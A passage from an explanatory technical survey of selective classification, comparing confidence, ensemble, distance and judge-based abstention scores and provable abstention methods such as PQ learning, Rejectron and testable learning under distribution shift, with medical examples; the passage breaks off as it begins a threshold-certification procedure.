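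The way a model was trained can also spoil the ranking. Label smoothing, a popular technique, lowers the training target for the right label slightly below 100% and spreads the rest over the other labels. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing lowers the top logit more when the answer is likely to be right, which brings the scores of right and wrong answers closer together. Normalising the logits after training recovers the lost performance. Because a more accurate model can have a worse score, the training method is worth checking before buying or building anything more elaborate.

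Despite its faults, the highest probability is hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields across many kinds of changed data and found that it performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat it across medical datasets, although this comparison covered only errors on familiar data.

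### Agreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. There are two easily confused ways to turn J networks into a score. One averages each network's own highest probability, whatever label it belongs to:

s(x) = (1/J) Σ_j max_k p_jk.

The other averages the probabilities for each label and then takes the highest:

s(x) = max_k (1/J) Σ_j p_jk.

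Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The first formula returns 0.9 and the second returns about 0.5, so only the second reflects the disagreement.

Dropout imitates an ensemble but requires training only one network. It switches off random parts of the network on each of K passes over the same input. The score can be the average probability of the chosen answer over the K passes, or the negative variance of that probability. In the mixed tests by Kamath and colleagues, with 30 passes, the average let the model answer 57% of questions at 80% accuracy. The model could answer 48% using the probability from one ordinary pass, and only 25% using the variance. Low variance is weak evidence of a right answer, since a network that gives its answer a 50% probability on every pass has zero variance.

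Another option is to save copies of one network at intervals during training and measure how often their answers disagree with the final network's, as *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes. This avoids training several networks, though each input still has to go through all the saved copies.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. An ensemble of five networks, scored by the average of their highest probabilities, ranked first at every coverage tested, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied at the top. At 70% coverage, the ensemble made about 8% fewer errors than a single network with the ordinary score on tasks with more than two labels, and there was practically no difference on two-label tasks. Training and running five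 networks takes about five times as much compute as one, which is a lot for gains of that size unless errors have very serious consequences.

Ensembles detect inputs for which the training data are consistent with several different rules. Li and colleagues point out that fewer rules remain consistent as the training set grows, even for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a classifier to recognise planes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate method to represent uncertainty about its parameters. As they added training data, its ability to flag other kinds of image fell towards that of a single ordinary model. Adding a hundred thousand scans like those already in the training set may therefore make an ensemble's members agree more on a disease absent from the training data.

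### Distance from the training data

Distance scores compare the features of a new input, written φ(x), with those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis score uses the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within classes:

s(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly vary. The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training example, and it doesn't assume any shape for the classes.

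To use a distance score, the designer has to run the training set through the model once and store each class's average features or, for nearest neighbours, the features themselves. After that, scoring an input can take very little time. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured 0.27 milliseconds for running an image through a small network and 0.008 milliseconds for computing a combined score that included a distance.

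Distance from the training data can flag an unfamiliar input even when the model is confident, provided that the features capture what makes the input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on planes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score told dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even when the features do contain the difference, it may appear in only a few of hundreds of directions. Picking the best directions with hindsight raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image did worse on others, so they can't be chosen without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

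Distance is also a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. Gogulapati tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, without any shift in the data. The AUC, here the chance that a random error is ranked less trustworthy than a random correct answer, was 0.92 for the model's highest class probability and 0.82 for the distance to the centre of the predicted class. Combining that distance with the highest probability and a similar measure of uncertainty gave an AUC of 0.88. The 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy included 34 errors with the combination, compared with 8 with the highest probability alone. Adding a signal can therefore make a safeguard worse, though this was a single training run with a very simple distance, and it didn't test how well distance works under shift.

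Shin and Kim offer an explanation and a remedy. Most feature distances mainly measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, and the highest probability already contains that information. They therefore remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measure the distance in what remains, from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They convert this distance and the highest probability into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparison with correctly answered validation images, and combine them:

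S(x) = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r.

The weight w is chosen using familiar validation data. Setting w to 1 ranks answers by highest probability alone, so the method can largely ignore the distance when it doesn't help. Gogulapati's combination was less protected against an unhelpful distance because it was fitted to predict the probability of error rather than to rank answers well. Shin and Kim's score ranked answers at least as well as the highest probability in 382 of 385 combinations of model and changed data. Many of the gains were small, though. For two versions of the same model, the AUC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the weaker original ranking and by 0.08 for the other. The largest gains came on natural changes, such as artistic renditions of familiar objects, and the smallest on artificial ones such as added blur or noise.

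### A separately trained judge

A designer can also train a second model, a judge, to predict whether the first one is right. One version, ConfidNet, starts from the observation that when a classifier errs, it has usually given the true label a low probability, even if its top label has a high one. Nobody knows the true label y at deployment, so ConfidNet trains a network c(x) to estimate the probability the classifier gives it, by minimising the average of

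(c(x) − p_y(x))².

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues found that question-answering models were overconfident outside their own domain. When the model gave an answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on other sources. Overconfidence alone needn't harm the ranking of answers by confidence, and ranking by the model's highest probability worked well when all the questions came from one source. When sources were mixed, however, wrong answers to unfamiliar questions ranked above right answers to familiar ones.

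Their judge used seven inputs: the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second source, then tested it on SQuAD mixed with a third source that neither model had seen. Averaged over 20 pairings, coverage at 80% accuracy was as follows:

| Use of the extra data | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
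| None, highest probability as the score | 48% |
| Added to the question-answering model's own training | 52% |
| None, judge trained on SQuAD only | 54% |
| Judge trained on SQuAD and the second source | 56% |
| Best possible ranking of the model's answers | 75% |

A few thousand examples helped more when used to train the model that decides when to abstain than when used to train the question-answering model. They helped even though they came from a different source than the unfamiliar test questions. The gain was larger when the two sources were similar, as with two datasets that both took passages from web snippets. No other source helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The experiments used a small language model from 2020, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but those systems still face the problem of handling a mix of familiar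 and unfamiliar inputs.

Judges take little compute to run, often a tiny fraction of what the main model uses. But they need labelled examples of the main model's mistakes, which are scarce when that model is accurate. Pugnana and colleagues also tested two methods that train the classifier on half the data and use the other half to learn where it errs. These were among the worst performers, perhaps because the classifier was trained on less data.

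A judge can also use the ensemble signals. In *DEGRE*, Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on an ensemble's average confidence and its internal disagreement. On twelve medical imaging benchmarks, the area under the risk-coverage curve (the selective risk averaged over all coverages) was 68% lower than with a standard ensemble. The broad comparisons found no method with a consistent advantage close to that size, so a hospital should try to reproduce the gain on its own images before paying for an ensemble.

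*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) trains a judge to withhold a model's probability when that probability is unreliable. For a model that outputs a risk figure, the reliability of its probabilities is a better target than the error rate. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, an ordinary selective predictor may well answer "no cancer" because that is probably right, but the doctor needs the 30%. The judge learns from artificially altered copies of the training data, and it reduced the paper's measure of calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with abstaining on low confidence.

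### An abstain option trained into the model

All the scores so far can be added to a finished model. The alternative is to train the model and its abstentions together. SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, has a shared body and three outputs: the prediction f(x), a selection value g(x) between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction h(x) used only in training. For a target coverage c, training minimises

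½ (R + λ max(0, c − φ)²) + ½ L_h.

Here R is the average loss of f with each example weighted by g, and φ, the coverage, is the average of g. The squared term penalizes the network for answering too few examples, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. L_h is the loss of the auxiliary output, which has to answer every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on a share c of the training set before it had learned useful features, and could settle on the wrong examples.

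SelectiveNet relies on the idea that a model allowed to skip a fifth of its inputs can specialize in the rest. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, it made errors on 0.86% of the images it answered, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network that used its highest class probability as the score. Training alone doesn't produce the target coverage. A version trained for 75% answered 80% of the test images, so the designer still has to adjust the threshold on new data, which needs no labels.

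SelectiveNet takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary network, but it must be trained separately for each target coverage. If a hospital loses two radiologists and wants fewer abstentions, it must retrain the model or accept one tuned for the old workload. In a broader test by Pugnana and colleagues on 44 datasets, an ordinary network that abstained when its highest class probability was low had a lower average error than SelectiveNet, though many of the differences between methods weren't statistically significant.

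Other designs add an extra label for abstention. One of them, Deep Gamblers, treats each training example as a bet and maximises the average of log(p_y + p_abstain/o), where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label and p_abstain is the probability it gives the extra label. Probability placed on the extra label always counts 1/o as much as probability placed on the correct label, so a lower o encourages more abstentions.

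This extra label needs no examples, but a designer can also train such a label on unfamiliar inputs and call it "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also tested a method that trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outliers. This improved detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the model should have handled.

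### The best possible score

What would an ideal score look like? Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from two distributions: p_c(x), which describes the inputs the model gets right, and p_w(x), which describes those it gets wrong. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, then gives the best score as their ratio:

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order works equally well.

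This agrees with Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem, with e(x) again the probability of error,

(1 − e(x)) / e(x) = (p_c(x) / p_w(x)) × (P(right) / P(wrong)).

The last factor is the same for every input, so ranking by the ratio means ranking by the chance of being right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. A common kind of scan makes up 2% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so the ratio is 0.2, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, and the chance of being right is 64%. A very rare kind makes up 0.01% of the right answers and 0.001% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 10 and the chance of being right is 99%. The model should answer the rare scan before the common one, because rarity lowers the chance of being right only if the scan is rarer among right answers than among wrong ones.

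Nobody knows the two distributions, so every practical score is an approximation. Heng and Soh prove that the highest probability is an optimal score if it equals the true chance of being right. The margin is optimal too if, in addition, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. They then change the distance scores to fit the theory. An ordinary nearest-neighbour score measures distance from all training examples, whereas theirs, called Δ-KNN, compares two distances:

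s(x) = log v_k(x) − log u_k(x).

Here u_k is the distance to the k-th nearest training example that the model got right, and v_k is the distance to the k-th nearest one it got wrong. In practice they average over the nearest k. The score is high when the examples the model got right are close and those it got wrong are far away. They make the same change to the Mahalanobis score, and they add either distance score to the margin, as s₁(x) + λs₂(x), with λ chosen so that neither term dominates.

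The tests of these scores under covariate shift used mixtures of familiar and changed data. The image tests added sketches, artistic renditions, blurred pictures and other variants of ImageNet, and the language test used Amazon reviews. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all coverages, in per cent.

| Score | CLIP (images) | EVA (images) | DistilBERT (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8.4 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
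| Margin | 5.7 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 9.8 | 5.6 | 21.3 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.9 | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13.8 |

(CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text, EVA an image classifier and DistilBERT a small language model. The columns use different test sets, so only comparisons within a column are fair.)

Comparing the two distances reduced the average risk substantially, from 9.8% to 5.9% for CLIP. But most of the improvement over the highest probability comes from the margin, which needs only the model's existing outputs. Adding Δ-KNN to the margin lowered the risk from 5.7% to 5.0% for CLIP and by very little for EVA. On reviews, no score or combination made much difference. The best combination, the modified Mahalanobis score plus the highest probability, had a risk of 13.6%.

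The method requires one extra pass through labelled training data, but a small fraction of that data is enough for most of the benefit. On ImageNet, Δ-KNN plus margin matched the margin alone with about one labelled image per class, and it had most of its full advantage over the margin with a tenth of the data. The Mahalanobis version is more sensitive to a shortage of data, and with 1% of the data, its combination with the margin had more than twice the average risk of the margin alone.

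The theory behind adding scores requires the two signals to combine as if each supplied separate evidence, but Shin and Kim found that distance and confidence largely overlap. Δ-KNN also has a problem with extremely strange inputs. A knee X-ray would be about equally far from the chest X-rays a model got right and from those it got wrong, so v_k and u_k would be nearly the same and Δ-KNN would be close to zero, however strange the image. Heng and Soh report that their methods also performed best on new classes, but a plain distance check is still a sensible addition where a model might receive entirely the wrong kind of input.

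### Two kinds of change in a leukaemia laboratory

Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues (2026) show in *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* how much a distance signal depends on the kind of change. Flow cytometry uses fluorescent markers to measure thousands of single cells. Their model uses these measurements to predict whether a patient's acute myeloid leukaemia has a mutation in the NPM1 gene. The mutation matters for early treatment, but molecular testing can take weeks to confirm it. They trained the model on data from 172 patients treated in Bordeaux in 2019 and 2020.

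One test group consisted of 156 patients from 2013 to 2018, measured with the same protocol. The other had 242 patients measured with a different panel, meaning a different set of markers and dyes. Legrand and colleagues kept only the measurements the panels had in common. They described each patient's cells by a probability distribution p and the training cells by another, q, and used the Jeffreys divergence between them as the distance:

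J(p, q) = ∫ (p(z) − q(z)) log(p(z)/q(z)) dz.

J is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The model abstains when J is above a threshold, which was set using labelled cases from a fifth of the test patients. The whole procedure was repeated 20 times.

Under the new panel, the median threshold kept about 60% of the correct cases and 20% of the wrong ones. When the model answered for all of these patients, it was right for 79% of them. With the threshold, it would answer for about 51 out of 100 patients and be wrong on 4, which lowers the error rate from 21% to 8%. It would abstain on the other 49, including 32 it would have answered correctly. That could be worthwhile if the fallback is a molecular test the patient will have anyway, but not if abstaining delays treatment.

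The same signal did not help with the older patients, whose measurements looked like the training data. The threshold kept more than 95% of both correct and wrong cases, and the model was still wrong for 16% of these patients. The pooled results look better, with an error rate of 33% among rejected patients and 13% among the rest, but nearly all the benefit came from the new panel. Legrand and colleagues recommend using the distance alongside the classifier's confidence and ordinary quality checks.

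The threshold also depended on labelled cases from the changed conditions. A laboratory that switched reagents this morning has none.

### A short guide to choosing

- If only the model's outputs are available, compare the highest probability with the margin. Both are free, and the margin did much better on changed images but slightly worse on reviews.
- If the features are available too, try adding Δ-KNN or Shin and Kim's distance. Keep the addition only if it improves the ranking of right and wrong answers on labelled cases, including some that are unlike the training data.
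- If there are labelled cases from some other unfamiliar source, use part of them to train a small judge. The source should resemble the expected deployment data as closely as possible.
- If errors are expensive and computing is cheap, average several networks.
- If the model may receive the wrong kind of input altogether, such as another body part or another marker panel, put a plain distance check in front of it with its own threshold. Judge this check on how well it spots those mix-ups.
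- Train abstention into the model only if it needs training anyway and the desired coverage is unlikely to change.

A team with no labelled unfamiliar cases can't tell whether a more elaborate score helps or harms, so it should start with the margin or the highest probability. It should spend the money it saves on labelling the first few hundred cases from the new site.

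## Abstention rules with proofs for unfamiliar inputs

The scores described so far carry no guarantee on inputs unlike the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a guarantee is possible if the model may abstain and the designer has a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. The guarantee holds under any covariate shift and, unlike certificates based on labelled samples, doesn't require labelled cases from the new source.

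### Why the model needs a batch of new inputs

Suppose patients have a disease exactly when one blood measurement lies in an interval whose endpoints are unknown. If the training data include both sick and healthy patients, the model can abstain in the two gaps between the sick patients' values and the nearest healthy ones, and make no errors elsewhere.

Now suppose every patient in the training data was healthy. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training values, so the model can rule out errors only by abstaining on every new value, which makes it useless even for familiar patients. A batch of unlabelled deployment patients helps, because many new patients in one gap are suspicious as a group, even if each one looks normal. The model can therefore abstain in gaps that contain more than, say, five patients from the batch, and answer "healthy" elsewhere. The true interval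 contains no training patient, so it fits inside a single gap, and the model makes at most five errors on the batch.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. After training on eight lower-case letters, they found one image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and added 3,000 copies of it to the test set, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, the network with a built-in abstain option, had an error rate of 77%, presumably on the copies alone, since half of the test images were ordinary letters. It processes each image separately, so if it accepts one misclassified image, it will accept nearly all the copies. Goldwasser and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to tell the unlabelled test images from the training images. With a suitable threshold on its output, both the error rate and the share of ordinary letters rejected were low.

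The batch mattered less when the change was natural. On a mix of lower-case and capital letters, SelectiveNet made errors on 0.8% of the images it answered, but it abstained on 21% of ordinary lower-case letters.

### Separate limits on errors and needless abstentions

Write P for the distribution of training inputs and Q for that of deployment inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, and it guarantees two things with high probability:

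- the model answers wrongly on at most a small share of inputs from Q;
- the model abstains on at most a small share of inputs from P.

The limit on errors is weaker than a limit on selective risk because it applies to errors as a share of all deployment inputs. If the model answers only 10% of inputs and gets 1% of all inputs wrong, its selective risk is 10%.

It may seem odd to limit abstentions on P when the model will be used on Q. But if every deployment input shows a new disease, the model should abstain on all of them, so no fixed limit on Q makes sense. The limit on P still has consequences for Q. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions,

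TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With a distance of 0.1 and an abstention rate of 1% on P, the model abstains on at most 11% of deployment inputs.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search for another classifier c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many as possible of the deployment inputs that h still answers.
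3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true rule is one of the candidates for c, because it also agrees with h on every training example. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the search would have found a disagreement at least that large and continued. The model never abstains on training examples, so it will rarely abstain on similar inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the loop ends after at most 1/ε rounds.

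The proof gives useful limits only with a great deal of data. Suppose there are n training examples and an equally large batch from deployment. The *VC dimension*, d, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a rule that compares a weighted sum of 49 measurements with a cut-off has d = 50. The limit on needless abstentions is about √(8d ln(2n)/n), and the limit on errors is twice that. For d = 50 and n = 100,000, the limits are 22% and 44%. Reducing the 22% to 1% takes about 75 million labelled examples. Better constants might lower these figures, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every family of classifiers.

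### Minimising the worst possible loss

Kalai and Kanade avoid the slow rate by replacing the separate limits with a single loss, in which an error counts as 1 and an abstention as α, as in Chow's rule. In PQ learning, abstaining on inputs that are rare in training but common at deployment uses up the allowance for needless abstentions, while answering risks errors. The single loss is measured on deployment inputs, so the model can abstain on each of these inputs for a loss of α.

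Their algorithm first trains a classifier h. The true rule could be any classifier in the family that fits all the training labels. For a given choice of abstentions, each of these candidates implies a loss on the batch, equal to the total penalty for abstaining plus the errors h would make if that candidate were true. The algorithm chooses the abstentions that minimize the largest of these losses.

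For example, suppose h has labelled ten new scans and α is 0.2. One candidate disagrees with h on scans 8, 9 and 10. Seven others each disagree with h on just one of the first seven scans.

| Scans the model abstains on | Cost of abstaining | Largest possible error rate | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Any two of 8, 9 and 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
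| All ten | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

For each of the ten scans, at least one candidate disagrees with h, so a rule that abstained wherever the training data left any doubt would abstain on all ten. The best choice is to abstain on two of the last three scans, because h can be wrong on at most one of the first seven. The algorithm can also output probabilities, such as abstaining on each of the last three scans with probability 2/3, which gives the same worst-case loss.

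There are usually far too many candidates to list. To find the worst one, Kalai and Kanade build an artificial dataset. It contains the training examples, which get very high weights, and the new inputs, which get the opposite of h's labels. A classifier with the fewest weighted errors on this dataset fits all the training labels and contradicts h as much as it can. A standard optimisation method repeats this search while adjusting the abstentions.

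The average loss on the batch is then, in expectation, at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d lg(3n)/n,

where lg is the logarithm to base 2 and the other symbols are as before. With α = 0.2, a distance of 0.1, d = 50 and n = 100,000, this is

0.2 × 0.1 + 2 × 50 × 18.2/100,000 ≈ 0.020 + 0.018 = 0.038.

A loss of 0.038 could mean abstaining on 19% of inputs with no errors, or answering everything with errors on 3.8%.

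The bound comes from comparing the algorithm with a hypothetical designer who knows exactly which deployment inputs are there because of the shift. Abstaining on those inputs would add about α times the distance to the designer's loss. The remaining inputs would look like training data, so the usual theory of learning bounds the loss on them by the other term. The algorithm isn't given this information, but it minimises the worst loss over all possible abstentions, including the designer's, so its worst loss can't be higher than the designer's.

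With n = 10,000 the bound rises to 0.17, and below about 8,100 examples it exceeds 0.2, the loss from abstaining on everything. The result is much more efficient than PQ learning, but the bound is still too loose to help a hospital with a few thousand labelled scans.

A tighter version of the bound accounts for shifts in which answering every input adds less loss than abstaining, as in the earlier example of inputs from half the training range. Suppose one kind of scan goes from 1% of inputs in training to 11% at deployment, and each kind looks the same as before. The distance is 0.1. With ten million training examples, the ordinary bound is about 0.020, nearly all of it from abstaining. But no input is more than 11 times as common as before, so answering every input multiplies the learning term by at most 11, and the tighter bound is 0.003. For a disease absent from training, no such factor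 exists, so the loss from abstaining remains in the bound.

The guarantee is for the expected loss because the number of unfamiliar inputs varies from batch to batch. Kalai and Kanade proved that some variation of order α/√n is unavoidable, though here it is only about 0.0006. A related bound holds with high probability when an attacker knows the model and can replace any inputs in the batch. This bound uses the share of inputs replaced instead of the distance.

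### What fails for neural networks

The proofs assume that an input's right answer is the same at test time as in training. This depends on the world, so a better model can't make it true. If the right answer changes (a conditional shift), as it might under a new definition of sepsis, the proofs no longer apply. The classification proofs also assume that each input has a single right answer, so they cover unfamiliar inputs but not ambiguous ones.

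**One assumption is that some classifier in the family is always right.** Ambiguous cases and wrong labels both break this assumption, so it fails in most medical tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if we know only that some classifier errs on at most a share η of both training and deployment cases, no method can always keep the rates of errors and needless abstentions both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

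A large neural network can often fit every training label, but this doesn't make the guarantee useful. If the network is flexible enough to fit the training labels along with flipped labels on most of the batch, the algorithm will find a candidate that contradicts h on those inputs and will abstain on almost everything. The VC dimension, d, also tends to grow with the number of weights. If d were a million, it would take about 3.7 billion labelled examples to bring the learning term down to the 0.018 in the earlier calculation.

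**Deployment inputs arrive in a batch.** A hospital can store a week of scans and process them overnight, but a car can't wait for a batch. Kalai and Kanade handle single inputs by adding each new one to a pool of earlier unlabelled inputs and rerunning the algorithm. But the pool has to come from the same source as the new input, so scans stored before an epidemic don't protect its first patients. Goldwasser and colleagues note that detecting a group of unusual scans afterwards could still be valuable because it might reveal the new disease.

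The algorithms need a training procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset, including the artificial ones. This is NP-hard even for simple families, such as rules of the form "A or B or C", meaning that no efficient method is known and most researchers expect none. Ordinary neural network training doesn't guarantee finding the best classifier. If it misses the candidate with the highest loss, the algorithm underestimates the worst loss and may answer when it should abstain. Kalai and Kanade note that similar methods have still been useful with neural networks, but without theoretical guarantees.

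For linear regression, where the average answer is a weighted sum of the measurements, Kalai and Kanade give an efficient algorithm that doesn't rely on such a procedure and allows noisy answers. However, its learning term shrinks more slowly, in proportion to log n/√n.

### A version that runs on neural networks

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Rejectron into a practical test, the Detectron, and published the code. Rejectron handles only two labels, its training sets grow with the square of n, and it does nothing to prevent overfitting, which they consider the most serious of the three obstacles they had to deal with.

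The Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of new inputs, giving priority to agreement. With ten new inputs, each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as one agreement on a training example, so even ten disagreements don't make up for losing one agreement. Flexible classifiers will disagree with the deployed one on some inputs in any batch, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the training with familiar inputs that were kept out of the training data and test whether the new batch produces significantly more disagreement.

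On images and tables, the Detectron detected harmful shifts better than existing tests, particularly with batches as small as ten inputs. This makes it the most usable of the methods here that derive from PQ learning. But it only flags a batch as a whole, and it doesn't certify an error rate for batches that pass.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), an algorithm must either reject a whole batch of inputs or return a classifier whose error rate on the new distribution is at most ε. It must also accept nearly always when the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, because otherwise it could meet the first requirement by rejecting every batch.

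A general method computes the average of every product of up to k measurements on the new inputs, and rejects the batch if any average differs too much from its value in training. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The proof works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose average squared difference is small on the training distribution. The squared difference is also a polynomial, so if the averages of the products match, its average is small on the new inputs too.

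This method avoids the exact training procedure and assumes nothing about the deployment inputs. However, it requires the training inputs to follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent coin flips, and the classifiers to be simple, such as weighted sums with a cut-off or small decision trees. It can run on small problems today, but the number of averages to compare grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million with 100 measurements and k = 4.

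Klivans and colleagues also cover imperfect labels. Their error limit grows in proportion to λ, the smallest total of training and deployment error that any one classifier in the family can achieve, and they proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If the right answers change for a fifth of patients but the inputs look exactly as before, the algorithm will accept the batch even though λ can be large.

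*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Its fastest algorithm with a guarantee runs in polynomial time and applies to networks with one hidden layer and a particular smooth activation function, trained on bounded inputs that satisfy a further technical condition. Networks that analyze scans have many layers, and nobody has shown that scans satisfy such conditions.

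If one patient in twenty has a new disease, rejecting the whole batch may deny the other nineteen a model that works for them. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when nothing is known about the training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole batch is not much easier to compute than deciding for each patient.

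When an algorithm rejects a batch, it has found some difference between the batch and the training data. The construction uses these differences to divide the inputs into regions until, in each region, either the algorithm accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one of the two sources. The model abstains in regions that consist almost entirely of deployment inputs. An efficient method for rejecting batches would therefore yield an efficient method for PQ learning, which researchers believe doesn't exist even for weighted sums with a cut-off. This is why the earlier results assume convenient training distributions. The same paper also avoids this difficulty for weighted sums by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data.

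### Removing suspicious inputs one by one

In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) return to abstaining on individual inputs, again assuming a known and well-behaved training distribution. They train a classifier and look for a polynomial in the measurements whose average is much larger over new inputs with a given predicted label than over training inputs with that label. The model abstains on inputs where the polynomial exceeds a cut-off, and they repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Each round removes a far larger share of the new inputs than of the training inputs, so needless abstentions stay rare.

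Comparing inputs within each predicted label lets the proof require only a small average difference between the two enclosing polynomials, which is a weaker condition than the earlier one of a small average squared difference. This matters most for rules such as "fever and cough, or low oxygen", which consist of alternatives that each combine several yes-or-no features. With m features and s alternatives, the exponent of m in the running time falls from roughly √s to roughly log² s. This is a large improvement in theory, but with logarithms to base 2 and hidden constants ignored, it starts only at about 65,000 alternatives, where both exponents are 256 and neither method is practical to run.

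The method still works with imperfect labels, but its error guarantee is weaker. Suppose the best classifier errs on 1% of both training and deployment cases, and the designer allows abstention on 10% of training-like inputs. The guaranteed upper limit on errors is then a little over 21% of deployment inputs. Allowing fewer abstentions on training-like inputs would raise that limit.

### Models that must know when to stop

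A self-driving car or a robot makes a sequence of decisions, and one bad action can lead to a situation that its training data doesn't cover. *Learning When to Stop* extends PQ learning to a model that imitates an expert. The model learns from full demonstrations in one environment and from recordings in a new environment that show the situations the expert went through but not the expert's actions, such as dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands. The model should rarely stop in the original environment, and in the new one it should do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

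Applying Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of a million for a drive of 1,000 steps. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, selects a small group of validators, which are other policies (rules for choosing actions) that also fit the demonstrations. The model stops as soon as any validator disagrees with its next action.

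Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random in the same way, then makes one the rival and the other 19 validators. By symmetry, the rival is the first to disagree with the model at most one time in 20. Combined with a result from game theory, this gives a way to choose validators that works on average against every rival that fits the demonstrations, including the expert. The number of validators depends on the tolerated failure rate and the required confidence, not on the length of the drive. The amount of data needed also doesn't grow with the length of the drive, as long as the total penalty for a bad drive stays bounded and the model uses the same policy at every step.

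The model may stop only after it has caused a situation from which even the expert can't recover, as could happen if a car handed control to its driver halfway through a skid. To account for this, the paper also bounds the loss over the whole journey when the expert takes over at the moment the model stops.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander that learned in calm conditions and then had to land in wind. Each of the 20 trials used 30 demonstrations and 30 unlabelled recordings. As the researchers raised the amount of disagreement needed for a handover, handovers in calm conditions quickly fell to nearly zero, while those in wind fell much more slowly. At a suitable setting, the lander flew itself in calm conditions and handed over control in wind.

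A version of this method can run today, but without the full guarantee. The simulated expert chose its actions partly at random, and there is no known efficient way to find the validators for such policies. The researchers instead sampled policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations and picked three that disagreed strongly with the model on the new recordings. The method also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, so before a car can learn when to pull over in a blizzard, someone must be recorded driving safely through it.

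## Setting the threshold and certifying the error rate

The algorithms in the previous section need no labelled cases from the new source, but they require more data than most hospitals have or stronger assumptions than most can justify. A team with a few hundred labelled cases from the place where the model will be used can take a simpler approach, testing thresholds on those cases and calculating an upper limit on the error rate with a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

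### The procedure

1. Fix the model and the score. Changing either one later voids the result.
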